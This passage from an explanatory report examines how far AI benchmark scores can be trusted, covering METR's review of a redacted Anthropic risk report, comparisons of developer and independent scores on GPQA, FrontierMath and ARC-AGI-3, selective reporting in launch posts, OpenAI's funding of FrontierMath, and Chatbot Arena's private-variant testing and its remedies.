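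METR couldn't rerun the benchmarks either. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Its analysis was independent, but it couldn't test the models itself, so the scores behind its estimate were self-reported. On benchmark scores alone, an outsider with a customer account and a released model can check better than METR could here.

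Access to private documents let METR make one check that no outsider could. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. In the unpublished version of its risk report, Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement may have been literally true, but it conveyed more confidence than the company had. Readers learned this nearly three months later, and only because an evaluator had seen both versions.

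Secrecy is most harmful when the evidence needs interpretation. A reader might reasonably take METR's word on a simple fact, such as whether a monitor was switched on. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team wasn't unanimous about the main conclusion. Without that evidence, a reader can't tell whether the dissenters had the better argument. METR acknowledged that the redactions left people relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

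His argument is hard to dismiss, because people who fear rapid AI progress don't want to publish instructions for it. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which would want to keep the same details from its competitors even if publishing them posed no danger. An outsider can't tell the two motives apart without seeing what Anthropic removed.

A second evaluator with access to the same evidence could say whether it reached the same conclusion. This would help most with the ambiguous material, and wouldn't require Anthropic to publish anything more. An evaluator could also publish a cryptographic commitment to its unredacted report, as a benchmark's creator can do with private questions, so that if the full text ever came out, people could confirm that nobody had rewritten it. Mowshowitz supports a more forceful remedy, having Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

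## Do independent scores differ from developers' own?

METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress depended on scores that Anthropic had measured itself. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can run the same tests and check the developer's scores. A score can be wrong, or it can be correct but obtained under unusually favourable settings or selected from a long list of mostly worse results. Repeating a test can expose the first two problems, but it doesn't show how the model did on tests that the developer left out.

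### Eight scores on one exam

The most direct comparison uses GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions. For each of eight developers, Epoch AI picked the best-performing model it had tested, then compared its own score for that model with the one in the developer's launch post, paper or documentation. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral endorsed.

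| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
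| Mistral Large | 48.6 (outside evaluator) | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

To test whether chance could explain the gap between a developer's score and its own, Epoch AI divided the gap by its standard error. For GPT-5, the gap is 1.2 and the standard error is 2.2, which gives a ratio of 0.55. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 59% of the time. The largest gaps in the table are one standard error, well below the 1.96 usually required for statistical significance. Epoch AI concluded that developers rarely exaggerate their scores systematically.

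The test is weak, though, because with these standard errors a developer could add 4 to 6 points to its score before Epoch AI's method flagged it. Most of each standard error comes from which questions happened to be in the exam, which hardly matters here because both sides presumably used the same 198. In Miller's worked example, the randomness that remains after 16 runs is only about 0.7 points. The method also errs in the opposite direction by ignoring luck in the developer's own result, which would be about 3 points if the developer ran the exam once.

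The size of the gaps is more reassuring than the statistics, since no developer's score was 3 or more points above Epoch AI's. Six of the seven self-reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points in the developers' favor. Seven coin tosses produce at least six heads about 6% of the time, so this could be chance, or developers could have a slight tendency to publish their better runs. Epoch AI looked for and found no signs of majority voting, in which a model answers each question many times and submits its most common answer.

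Epoch AI compared only each developer's best model, which left out the unexplained gap it had already found for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model scored 65% in Anthropic's test and 55% in Epoch AI's. The difference is more than three standard errors, and one that large would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries. The eight-model comparison is therefore good evidence about flagship models on a short multiple-choice exam, where there is relatively little to adjust, but much weaker evidence about older models or agent tests.

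### The fall in o3's score

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 with a score of about 25% on FrontierMath. The version it released the following April scored about 10% in Epoch AI's own test.

Epoch AI was not involved in OpenAI's runs and suggests three possible reasons for the difference in scores. OpenAI may have used a more powerful internal scaffold, or let the model do more computation on each problem. It may also have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290.

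The choice of problems probably wasn't the whole explanation. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set included all 180 and the model had failed every additional problem, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 16%. So the released model probably solved fewer of the original problems, because of the scaffold, the amount of computation or changes to the model between December and April.

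Epoch AI's score isn't necessarily more accurate than the developer's, since some of its earlier scores were probably too low. Models were increasingly reaching its token limit, so in November 2025 it raised the limit tenfold, to a million tokens per problem, and retested a selection of strong recent models.

Technical faults can lower an independent score as well. When Epoch AI ran Grok 4 on FrontierMath's hardest tier in July 2025, 8 of the 48 attempts hit server errors, and the rules generally counted these as wrong answers. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. If it had also solved the eight problems that hit errors, it would have scored 19%. That is very unlikely, but the published margin of error of 2 points doesn't cover the possibility.

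Which o3 score is more useful depends on the reader's purpose. A customer choosing a product in April 2025 needed the 10% score. Someone forecasting what AI would soon be able to do might have learned more from the 25% score, if they knew how much computation it took.

### One evaluator, two scores

The dispute over ARC Prize's puzzle games began when OpenAI objected to GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8%. OpenAI blames the harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again from only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began to delete the oldest moves.

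OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletions. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. The company argued that evaluators should use these settings because ChatGPT and Codex do. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

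ARC Prize has since started running models both ways. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports most of the scores below. The adapted score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the setup but lists a score far above the model's standard one.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to the developer's interface |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
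| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first with the adapted harness but trails Fable 5.2 by 11 points with the standard one. Both of its scores come from ARC Prize's own results, so the gap between them can't be explained by a developer overstating its model's performance. An independent evaluator can correctly report scores of 70% and 100% for the same model with different harnesses.

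A developer's interests affect which number it quotes. In its launch post for the original GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" and didn't mention the harness in that passage. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that people then compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The technology site admits that it made the same comparison in its launch coverage. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement.

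A reader of ARC Prize's *Results* could easily repeat the mistake, because the page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same benchmark column, with no label to show that the setup changed.

### The best of several runs

Developers can also run a test several times and publish the highest score. OpenAI states in its launch post for Astra that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across the model's reasoning settings. ARC Prize tried six settings with the adapted harness and got scores from 96.7% to 99.9%. The "high" setting scored best, while "max", which allows the most reasoning, scored 98.6%. Extra reasoning may occasionally lower scores, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

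Choosing the highest score from several settings biases the result upward, because the highest score is partly luck. If six settings are equally good and randomness typically moves each score by 3 points, the best of the six will be almost 4 points too high on average. Scores near 100% leave little room for this bias, but on a harder test it could determine which model appears to lead. Independent evaluators can introduce the same bias, since Epoch AI also uses each model's best result when it calculates its index.

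Fortune reporter Emily Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's post and found that five metrics had changed within about three hours on launch day (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026). Astra's reported hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, fell from 4.2% to 2% and later went back to 4.2%.

The score changes on FrontierMath's hardest tier are easier to understand as numbers of problems. The tier has 41 private problems, so each is worth about 2.4 percentage points, and all the published percentages match whole numbers of correct answers.

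| Model | First version | Early evening | By the next evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 (97.6%) | 40 (97.6%) | 40 (97.6%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 (87.8%) | 32 (78%) | 34 (83%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 (83%) | 33 (80.5%) | 34 (83%) |

Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 went from four problems to eight and then to six, while Astra's score stayed the same. Forlini notes that OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards instead of running the tests itself, but she doesn't explain where the three scores for Fable 5.1 came from.

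Some of the edits worked against OpenAI. Two Anthropic models gained between 1 and 2 points on a health test. Sol's score on OpenAI's version of ExploitBench rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, which made Astra's improvement over it look smaller. OpenAI later said the higher figure came from a reasoning level customers can't buy, and that it was considering restoring the 5.5% figure.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made the edits to give its best estimate of the models people can use. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers who study AI evaluation, were more suspicious and described how companies rerun tests under different conditions to raise their scores. They also found that Astra's system card, the technical document that accompanies the model, doesn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Without that number, nobody outside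 OpenAI can tell whether the difference between 4.2% and 2% could be due to chance.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the data company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the edits, because the model version, settings and grading often change in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to say what changed whenever they revise a score. That would take OpenAI very little effort and would have answered most of Forlini's questions.

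### How many scores anyone has checked

These cases are unusual partly because they have two scores to compare. Reuel and colleagues found 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark in the *Evaluation Cards* database, and 98.2% of them had scores from only one party. That leaves about 900 that anyone could cross-check.

The single reporter is often an outsider, so the 98% figure is not the share of results that developers alone reported. That share was 15.1% for agent benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The developer-only agent results lack a cross-check, which would be especially useful because an agent's score depends so heavily on its scaffold.

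Reuel and colleagues also looked at 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model. In 94 of them (52%), the scores differed by more than 5%. This doesn't show that half of all developers' claims fail an independent check.

The 5% threshold doesn't account for sampling noise. Based on the figures in Miller's example, if two organisations each ran the same model once on GPQA Diamond with identical settings, their scores would differ by more than 5 points over a fifth of the time. On a test with only 41 questions, that would happen more than half the time, even if everyone involved were honest.

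The organisations also use different prompts, scaffolds and length limits, which the database rarely records. The count doesn't show who had the higher score either, so it doesn't distinguish developers that reported too low a number from those that exaggerated. Across all the combinations with more than one reporter, only 7.2% exceeded the threshold. The two rates come from the same database but differ so much that neither is a good estimate of how often developers mislead people.

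### Choosing which tests to show

A developer can give a false impression even if every score it publishes is accurate. If a new model is exactly as good as the old one and the developer runs 20 tests, luck will raise about ten scores and lower about ten. A launch post that includes only the ten increases will appear to show general progress, and an independent rerun will confirm every score in it.

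In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. They found 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in the announcement of just one model. Even the most common, the competition-mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16%.

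Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, but developers presented it as a coding test in only 54% of the announcements that used it. In others, they listed it under reasoning or agent skills, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Many developers tested their models on benchmarks they had helped create. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models, and more than half of these dated from 2025. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. A developer may have good reasons to build a benchmark, especially for a skill that nobody else measures yet, but it also decides what counts as success.

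Known faults didn't seem to stop developers from citing a benchmark either. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the test's mentions in 2025 launch announcements came after that estimate.

This is strong evidence that launch announcements are hard to compare, but weaker evidence that developers hide bad results, because Baack and colleagues couldn't see which tests the companies had run and left out. The sample also includes models that generate images, audio or video, for which some benchmarks, such as mathematics tests, aren't relevant. Developers may publish more results in technical documents, which the researchers excluded because they wanted to study what companies tell the general public.

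### What an independent suite corrects

An independent evaluator can catch a wrong score by repeating the test if the error is larger than the noise. It needs the questions, so it can't check tests that a developer keeps private, such as OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark. A successful check also confirms only the score on that benchmark. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version of the model instead of the released one. Meta denied this, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results. Llama 4 Maverick still passed Epoch AI's check on GPQA Diamond.

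Favourable settings are harder to correct. If every model is tested with the same harness, developers can't choose their own, which makes the scores easier to compare but not more accurate. According to TNW, Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3, where the model had previously scored 30.2%. Anyone relying on the lower score would badly underestimate what a capable engineering team could do with the same model.

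An independent suite is most useful for countering a developer's choice of tests that favour its own model. If the evaluator runs the same tests on every model and publishes all the results, the developer can't leave out the bad ones. When Artificial Analysis first tested GPT-6 Astra, it measured a hallucination rate of 51% on its factual-knowledge test, down from 92% for Sol. But the two models tied overall, and Astra did worse than Sol on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents, which OpenAI had little reason to mention in a launch post.

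This protection depends on the evaluator choosing its list before seeing the results, which is why critics objected when Artificial Analysis revised its index during Astra's launch. An outside evaluator usually has less to gain from such a change than the developer does, but it may not if it relies on the developer for money or early access.

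## Do ties between evaluators and developers distort results?

A developer that pays an evaluator or gives it early access to its models can affect published scores. The developer may see the test questions beforehand, or try several models on the test and disclose only the best result. It may also collect more data from the test than its rivals do and train on that data. An evaluator that wants to keep a client may become more lenient when it chooses tests, sets rules or writes up results.

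A *conflict of interest* means that the evaluator has a reason to favour the developer. It doesn't always bias the procedure, and even a biased procedure can produce an accurate score. Two well-documented cases, FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena, differ in how much they prove about whether such ties distort results.

### Who owned FrontierMath

OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI to write the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath. The contract gave OpenAI ownership of the problems and access to the statements and solutions, apart from a planned holdout set. Epoch AI kept the right to test any company's models on them and publish the results.

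Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. It needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role and had asked before the announcement, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before it unveiled o3 on 20 December. o3 scored 25% on the benchmark, and no earlier model had passed 2%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch AI then added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. The sentence didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions, so readers who compared o3 with other companies' models couldn't know that OpenAI was the only developer with access to them.

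Many of the 60 or more mathematicians who helped write the problems didn't know either. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and many assumed that only Epoch AI would use them. The contract had allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, admitted that the organization had disclosed OpenAI's funding only to contributors who asked. OpenAI's terms therefore explain why Epoch AI didn't disclose the funding publicly, but Epoch AI was responsible for not telling most contributors.

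This mattered to contributors because a hard exam can help a company improve its models as well as measure them. A company that can run the exam whenever it likes can compare many small experimental models and keep the training methods that produce the best scores. A mathematician willing to help the public track AI might not have wanted to help one company develop it.

OpenAI made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the FrontierMath problems. A written promise would have been easier to enforce, though outsiders couldn't have checked either without seeing OpenAI's training data. A promise not to train on the problems also doesn't clearly rule out using scores on them to choose between training methods. OpenAI has denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3.

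### What the holdout set could detect

When critics raised these concerns, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI pointed to a separate set of problems that OpenAI hadn't seen, but Epoch AI was still developing that set. Elliot Glazer, its lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's score, but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on those problems.

Epoch AI then explained that the holdout would contain 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called the messages about the holdout muddled and objected that OpenAI would still own and see the statements. His objection was reasonable, since OpenAI could hire experts to solve the problems.

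Even a completely secret holdout of this size could have detected only a large effect. Suppose a model has seen the solutions to 250 problems but not to the other 50, and the two sets are equally hard. If its score is about p, the gap between the sets has to exceed

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) × (1/250 + 1/50))

to stand out from chance at the usual standard. For a score of 25%, that is about 13 percentage points. The table converts the threshold into numbers of problems.

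| Score on the 250 seen problems | Expected number solved out of 50 unseen, without cheating | Number solved that would look suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0 |
| 25% | 12 or 13 | 6 or fewer |
| 50% | 25 | 17 or fewer |

A model that scored about 10%, as the released o3 did, would have had to fail all 50 held-out problems before the gap between its scores on the seen and held-out problems looked suspicious. For a model that scored 25%, the comparison would have missed a 13-point gain on the seen problems from access to the solutions about half the time. The gain would have had to be about 19 points for the comparison to detect it four times in five.

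The threshold is high mainly because the holdout is small. With an unlimited number of seen problems and 50 unseen ones, the threshold at 25% would still be 12 points, whereas splitting the 300 problems equally would lower it to about 10. Running another company's model on both sets to check whether one is harder needn't add noise to the comparison. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the threshold stays at about 13 points.

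A holdout works best for detecting memorised solutions. If OpenAI had used FrontierMath to find training methods that made its models better at mathematics in general, scores would have risen on both the holdout and the other problems, leaving no gap between them. The scores would have been genuine, but OpenAI would have had a development tool that its rivals lacked.

OpenAI's later models show no sign of memorisation. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 private problems at least once. Epoch AI had withheld 20 of the 48 from OpenAI, and five of the eight solved problems were among those 20, compared with about three if they had been spread evenly. GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro also did better on the withheld problems than on the others. FrontierMath is therefore proof of a serious conflict of interest and of unequal access to a test, but it doesn't prove that any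 score was false.

### What Epoch AI changed

By June 2025, Sevilla had acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". Epoch AI promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access to them, either by publishing the questions or by selling access to any company. It also promised to tell all contributors who was paying and to name the funders when it released a benchmark.

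The ownership rule did not apply to Tier 4, which OpenAI had already commissioned. Tier 4 has a private holdout of 20 of its 50 problems (Epoch AI, 2026). This is a much larger share than the original holdout, but still too few problems for a precise comparison. The benchmark's page now discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access.

Epoch AI has applied the new approach to a collection of unsolved mathematical problems, for which it writes *verifiers*, programs that check proposed solutions. It offers the verifiers for a fee and commits to giving access uniformly and never exclusively, according to its *FrontierMath* page for these problems. OpenAI paid for work on a verifier in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our funding*. Uniform terms are a clear improvement, but a university group may struggle to pay a fee that OpenAI could easily afford.

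None of these rules directly addresses whether OpenAI's money influenced Epoch AI's judgement. The best evidence on that question comes from April 2025, when Epoch AI published a much lower score for o3 than OpenAI had announced, while it was still preparing Tier 4 for OpenAI. An evaluator trying to please its client could have delayed the test or hidden the result.

Epoch AI also seems to get most of its money from donations rather than clients. It raised $10.3 million from donors and collaborators in 2025, and the donations it lists for that year total about $10 million. Unless it counts fees separately or spreads grants over several years, its clients together probably supplied only a small share of its money. They included OpenAI's rivals xAI and Google DeepMind. Having competing clients gives Epoch AI less reason to favour any one of them, but it could still have a reason to be lenient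 towards the industry as a whole.

Early access to models may also put pressure on evaluators. In its June 2025 statement, Epoch AI worried that confidentiality agreements for pre-release tests might stop it from sharing what it learned. It later tested GPT-5.4 before release and disclosed this in its announcement, along with exactly which problems and solutions OpenAI had, but it didn't describe the terms of its access.

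### Chatbot Arena's private tests

Chatbot Arena, the voting site that later became LMArena and then Arena, has no fixed exam for a developer to buy. It turns its visitors' votes into ratings with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical method in which the gap between two ratings determines how often one model should beat the other:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A model rated 20 points above another should win about 53% of the votes between them, and one rated 100 points above should win about 64%. These estimates are fair only if the votes behind each rating are a representative sample. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues at Cohere Labs, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions, shows how private testing could make the sample unrepresentative.

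Developers could enter unreleased models under code names, see their ratings and withdraw the ones they didn't want. The public leaderboard listed only released models, so a company could test many versions of a model and release the one with the highest rating without readers knowing how many others it had tried.

Singh and colleagues collected votes from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had built them. If a model consistently named the same company, they attributed it to that company. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for images. The startup Reka had one, and no academic lab had any.

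The method has weaknesses. Models sometimes misidentify their makers, and the three months included a major Meta launch, so other companies may have tested just as heavily at other times. Some of the researchers also had a stake in the outcome because they worked at Cohere, which builds models that compete on the leaderboard. The study began after they noticed that a Cohere model appeared in fewer votes than they expected.

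### How much the best of 27 gains from luck

Picking the best-rated variant inflates a rating in the same way as picking a model's best reasoning setting. Suppose a developer enters equally good variants whose ratings each have a typical error of 10 points. On average, the highest rating among ten variants will be about 15 points too high (1.54 times the typical error), and the highest among 27 will be about 20 points too high (2.0 times).

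The error is about 347/√n points after n votes against evenly matched opponents, ignoring ties, so it falls to 10 points after roughly 1,200 votes.

| Equally good variants tested | Average inflation after 1,200 votes each | Average inflation after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

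The developer can produce this effect just by picking the variant with the best rating, without cheating or even knowing that the effect exists.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers. One copy was rated 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models from other developers between them. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the organisers objected that the margins of error overlap, so the ratings don't differ meaningfully. That is correct, since each rating had a margin of error of about 11 points and a gap of 17 could easily be chance. But it doesn't answer the complaint that a developer who can discard the lower rating can gain several places by chance.

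Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059. That gap is slightly too big for luck to explain easily, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version, and choosing it isn't a statistical error. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that any substantial gain has to come from a better model.

The two sides also disagree about how large the inflation is. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in their summary of the simulation, but about 50 points from testing 20 in their detailed account. The two figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because the gain should grow with the number of variants. LMArena points out that the researchers chose the spread of ratings. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a spread of about 27 points, far more than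 voting error alone would produce after 1,200 votes.

LMArena estimates the inflation at 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. It also says that the inflation disappears as new visitors vote. This is true in the long run, but how quickly it happens depends on whether the old votes still count. If the best of 27 variants has 1,200 votes from private testing and then receives 2,000 after release, pooling all the votes would reduce an inflation of 20 points to between 7 and 8. Counting only the new votes would remove it immediately.

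Private testing biased the procedure in favour of developers that tested many variants. The effect of luck was probably 10 to 20 points, enough to reorder closely ranked models but not to make a poor model a leading one.

### Unequal shares of the data

Each vote also gives a developer a real user's question, which it can use to improve its models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data from the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weights models together received 29.7%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%, or 68 times as much as leading academic and nonprofit labs combined.

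Several practices contributed to the gap. Models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while Reka's appeared in at most 3.3%. Private variants also collected questions, and Cohere's share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three. A developer that ran its own model saw every question sent to it, while one that relied on another company's servers often had to request a 20% sample.

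LMArena also stopped showing some models. The researchers counted 205 that had almost disappeared from battles without an announcement, while the official list of retired models had only 47. LMArena removed 80% of proprietary models and 88% of open-weights ones. The difference is modest, but it further reduced the data that developers of open models could collect.

A live test is harder to memorise than a fixed one, but old questions still help predict new ones because many visitors ask the same things. Among 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere received, about 20% were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the questions from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

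To estimate the value of this data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. They then used GPT-4o to judge each version's answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
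|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26 percentage points, or 112% in relative terms. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell slightly, so the training seems to have made the model better at Arena-style questions but not more knowledgeable.

LMArena correctly replied that the experiment doesn't show a 112% gain on the leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's, but this correlation comes from models built in many different ways. It may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena questions.

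The experiment shows that the data is valuable, and the unequal shares show which companies had more of it. Neither shows that a particular company trained on the data, or how many rating points it gained if it did.

### The Llama 4 listing and Arena's reply

One listing did mislead readers. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, but the version on the leaderboard wasn't the one Meta had released to the public. The organisers wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the customised version's battles and added the public version to the site. The original rating may have measured the customised model accurately, but it misrepresented the model people could download.

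LMArena rejected most of *The Leaderboard Illusion*'s broader claims of favouritism. It said that any developer could test as many private variants as the site had room for, and that large companies entered more because they built more. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had for OpenAI or xAI. This weakens the claim that LMArena reserved private testing for the biggest companies, though LMArena did not give a different count for Meta.

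The two sides also disagreed about whether the policy was secret. In March 2024, LMArena had published rules for testing unreleased models. But in its reply it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every developer could test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing rules hadn't made this clear. The two sides also disagreed about the share of open models on the leaderboard, largely because they defined "open" differently. LMArena included open-weights models such as Llama and Gemma and got 40.9%, compared with the researchers' 8.8%.

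In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) was disappointed that LMArena's first responses didn't address cherry-picking. LMArena had stressed that it published only the score of the model a company released, which Willison saw as the source of the problem. He suggested a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and all their scores.

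### The current rules

LMArena changed several rules within a month. Under the policy it published on 27 May, LMArena (2025) labelled a model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. A developer that tested exactly ten would have avoided the label, even though luck could have added about 15 points to its best score. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the leaderboard. Outsiders can use those votes to recalculate the published ratings, but the data may not include votes for variants that developers withdrew.

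Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, closes the gap at ten variants. Any model that a developer tested anonymously now has a "preliminary" score until it receives enough new votes, though the policy no longer specifies how many. If visitors can try a model on Arena before its general release, the developer must also confirm in writing that the tested version is the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two versions differ, which addresses the problem with Llama 4.

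Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test multiple unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw any variant. It sets no fixed limit on the number of variants and doesn't require anyone to publish that number. By contrast, once Arena begins testing a publicly released model, it can't stop the test and will publish the score. Applying that rule to private variants would end selective disclosure.

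Arena also still shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve. And it now has a stronger financial conflict than in 2025, because it sells evaluations to companies that it ranks. An October 2026 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains a scoring change to "the community and our customers". Explaining the change publicly is good practice, but some of those customers have a stake in the result.

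### A remedy for each problem

Each way of influencing a score needs its own remedy.

| How the tie can affect results | Most direct remedy | What the remedy can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sees the test | The evaluator owns the questions, gives every developer the same access and keeps a large holdout | Developers can still use the visible questions to guide their work |
| The developer chooses which results appear | The evaluator registers every test before it starts and publishes every result | Developers can run other tests privately |
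| The developer gets more data than its rivals | The evaluator gives every developer the same data at the same time | Everyone may train for the test |
| The developer influences the evaluator's judgement | The evaluator discloses payments and terms, fixes the rules beforehand and lets someone else repeat the test | An evaluator may still soften its wording or avoid awkward questions |

Disclosure is the easiest of these measures, and there is little excuse for leaving it out, but it has limits. If Epoch AI had disclosed FrontierMath's ties to OpenAI in November 2024, mathematicians could have decided whether to take part and readers could have treated o3's score with more caution, but OpenAI would still have had the solutions. A disclosure is most useful when it covers what the developer can see and veto as well as what it pays.

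Registration removes the chance to choose what to report after seeing the results. Medical researchers register clinical trials for the same reason. An evaluator would publish a dated entry with the model's code name, the tests, the settings and the number of runs, then add the scores whatever they were. The evaluator could keep the developer's identity confidential until launch. Registration would also discourage an evaluator from dropping a test because a client's model did badly on it.

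Publishing every result would be the most complete solution for Arena, but developers might then test fewer experimental models there, and visitors enjoy trying them. Singh and colleagues also recommend strictly limiting the number of variants. With a limit of three and an error of 10 points in each rating, luck would add about 8 points to the best rating, compared with 20 for the best of 27.

A simpler fix would be to rank a released model only on votes cast after its release. Developers could still use private tests to find their best version, which is the benefit LMArena defends, but the lucky votes that helped them choose it would no longer count. The model would appear on the leaderboard days or perhaps weeks later, so developers would have no ranking to advertise on launch day. This wouldn't give developers equal access to data, so LMArena would also have to share the same sample of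 conversations with all of them or share none.

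## Do public results change what companies and governments do?

Evaluators often defend publication as a way to hold AI companies to account. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the information behind them, so it lets outside evaluators see more of it and report their conclusions. Accountability also depends on someone acting on those conclusions. A developer could fix a fault or delay a release, a customer could choose another model, or a regulator could step in.

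### How companies responded to 179 findings

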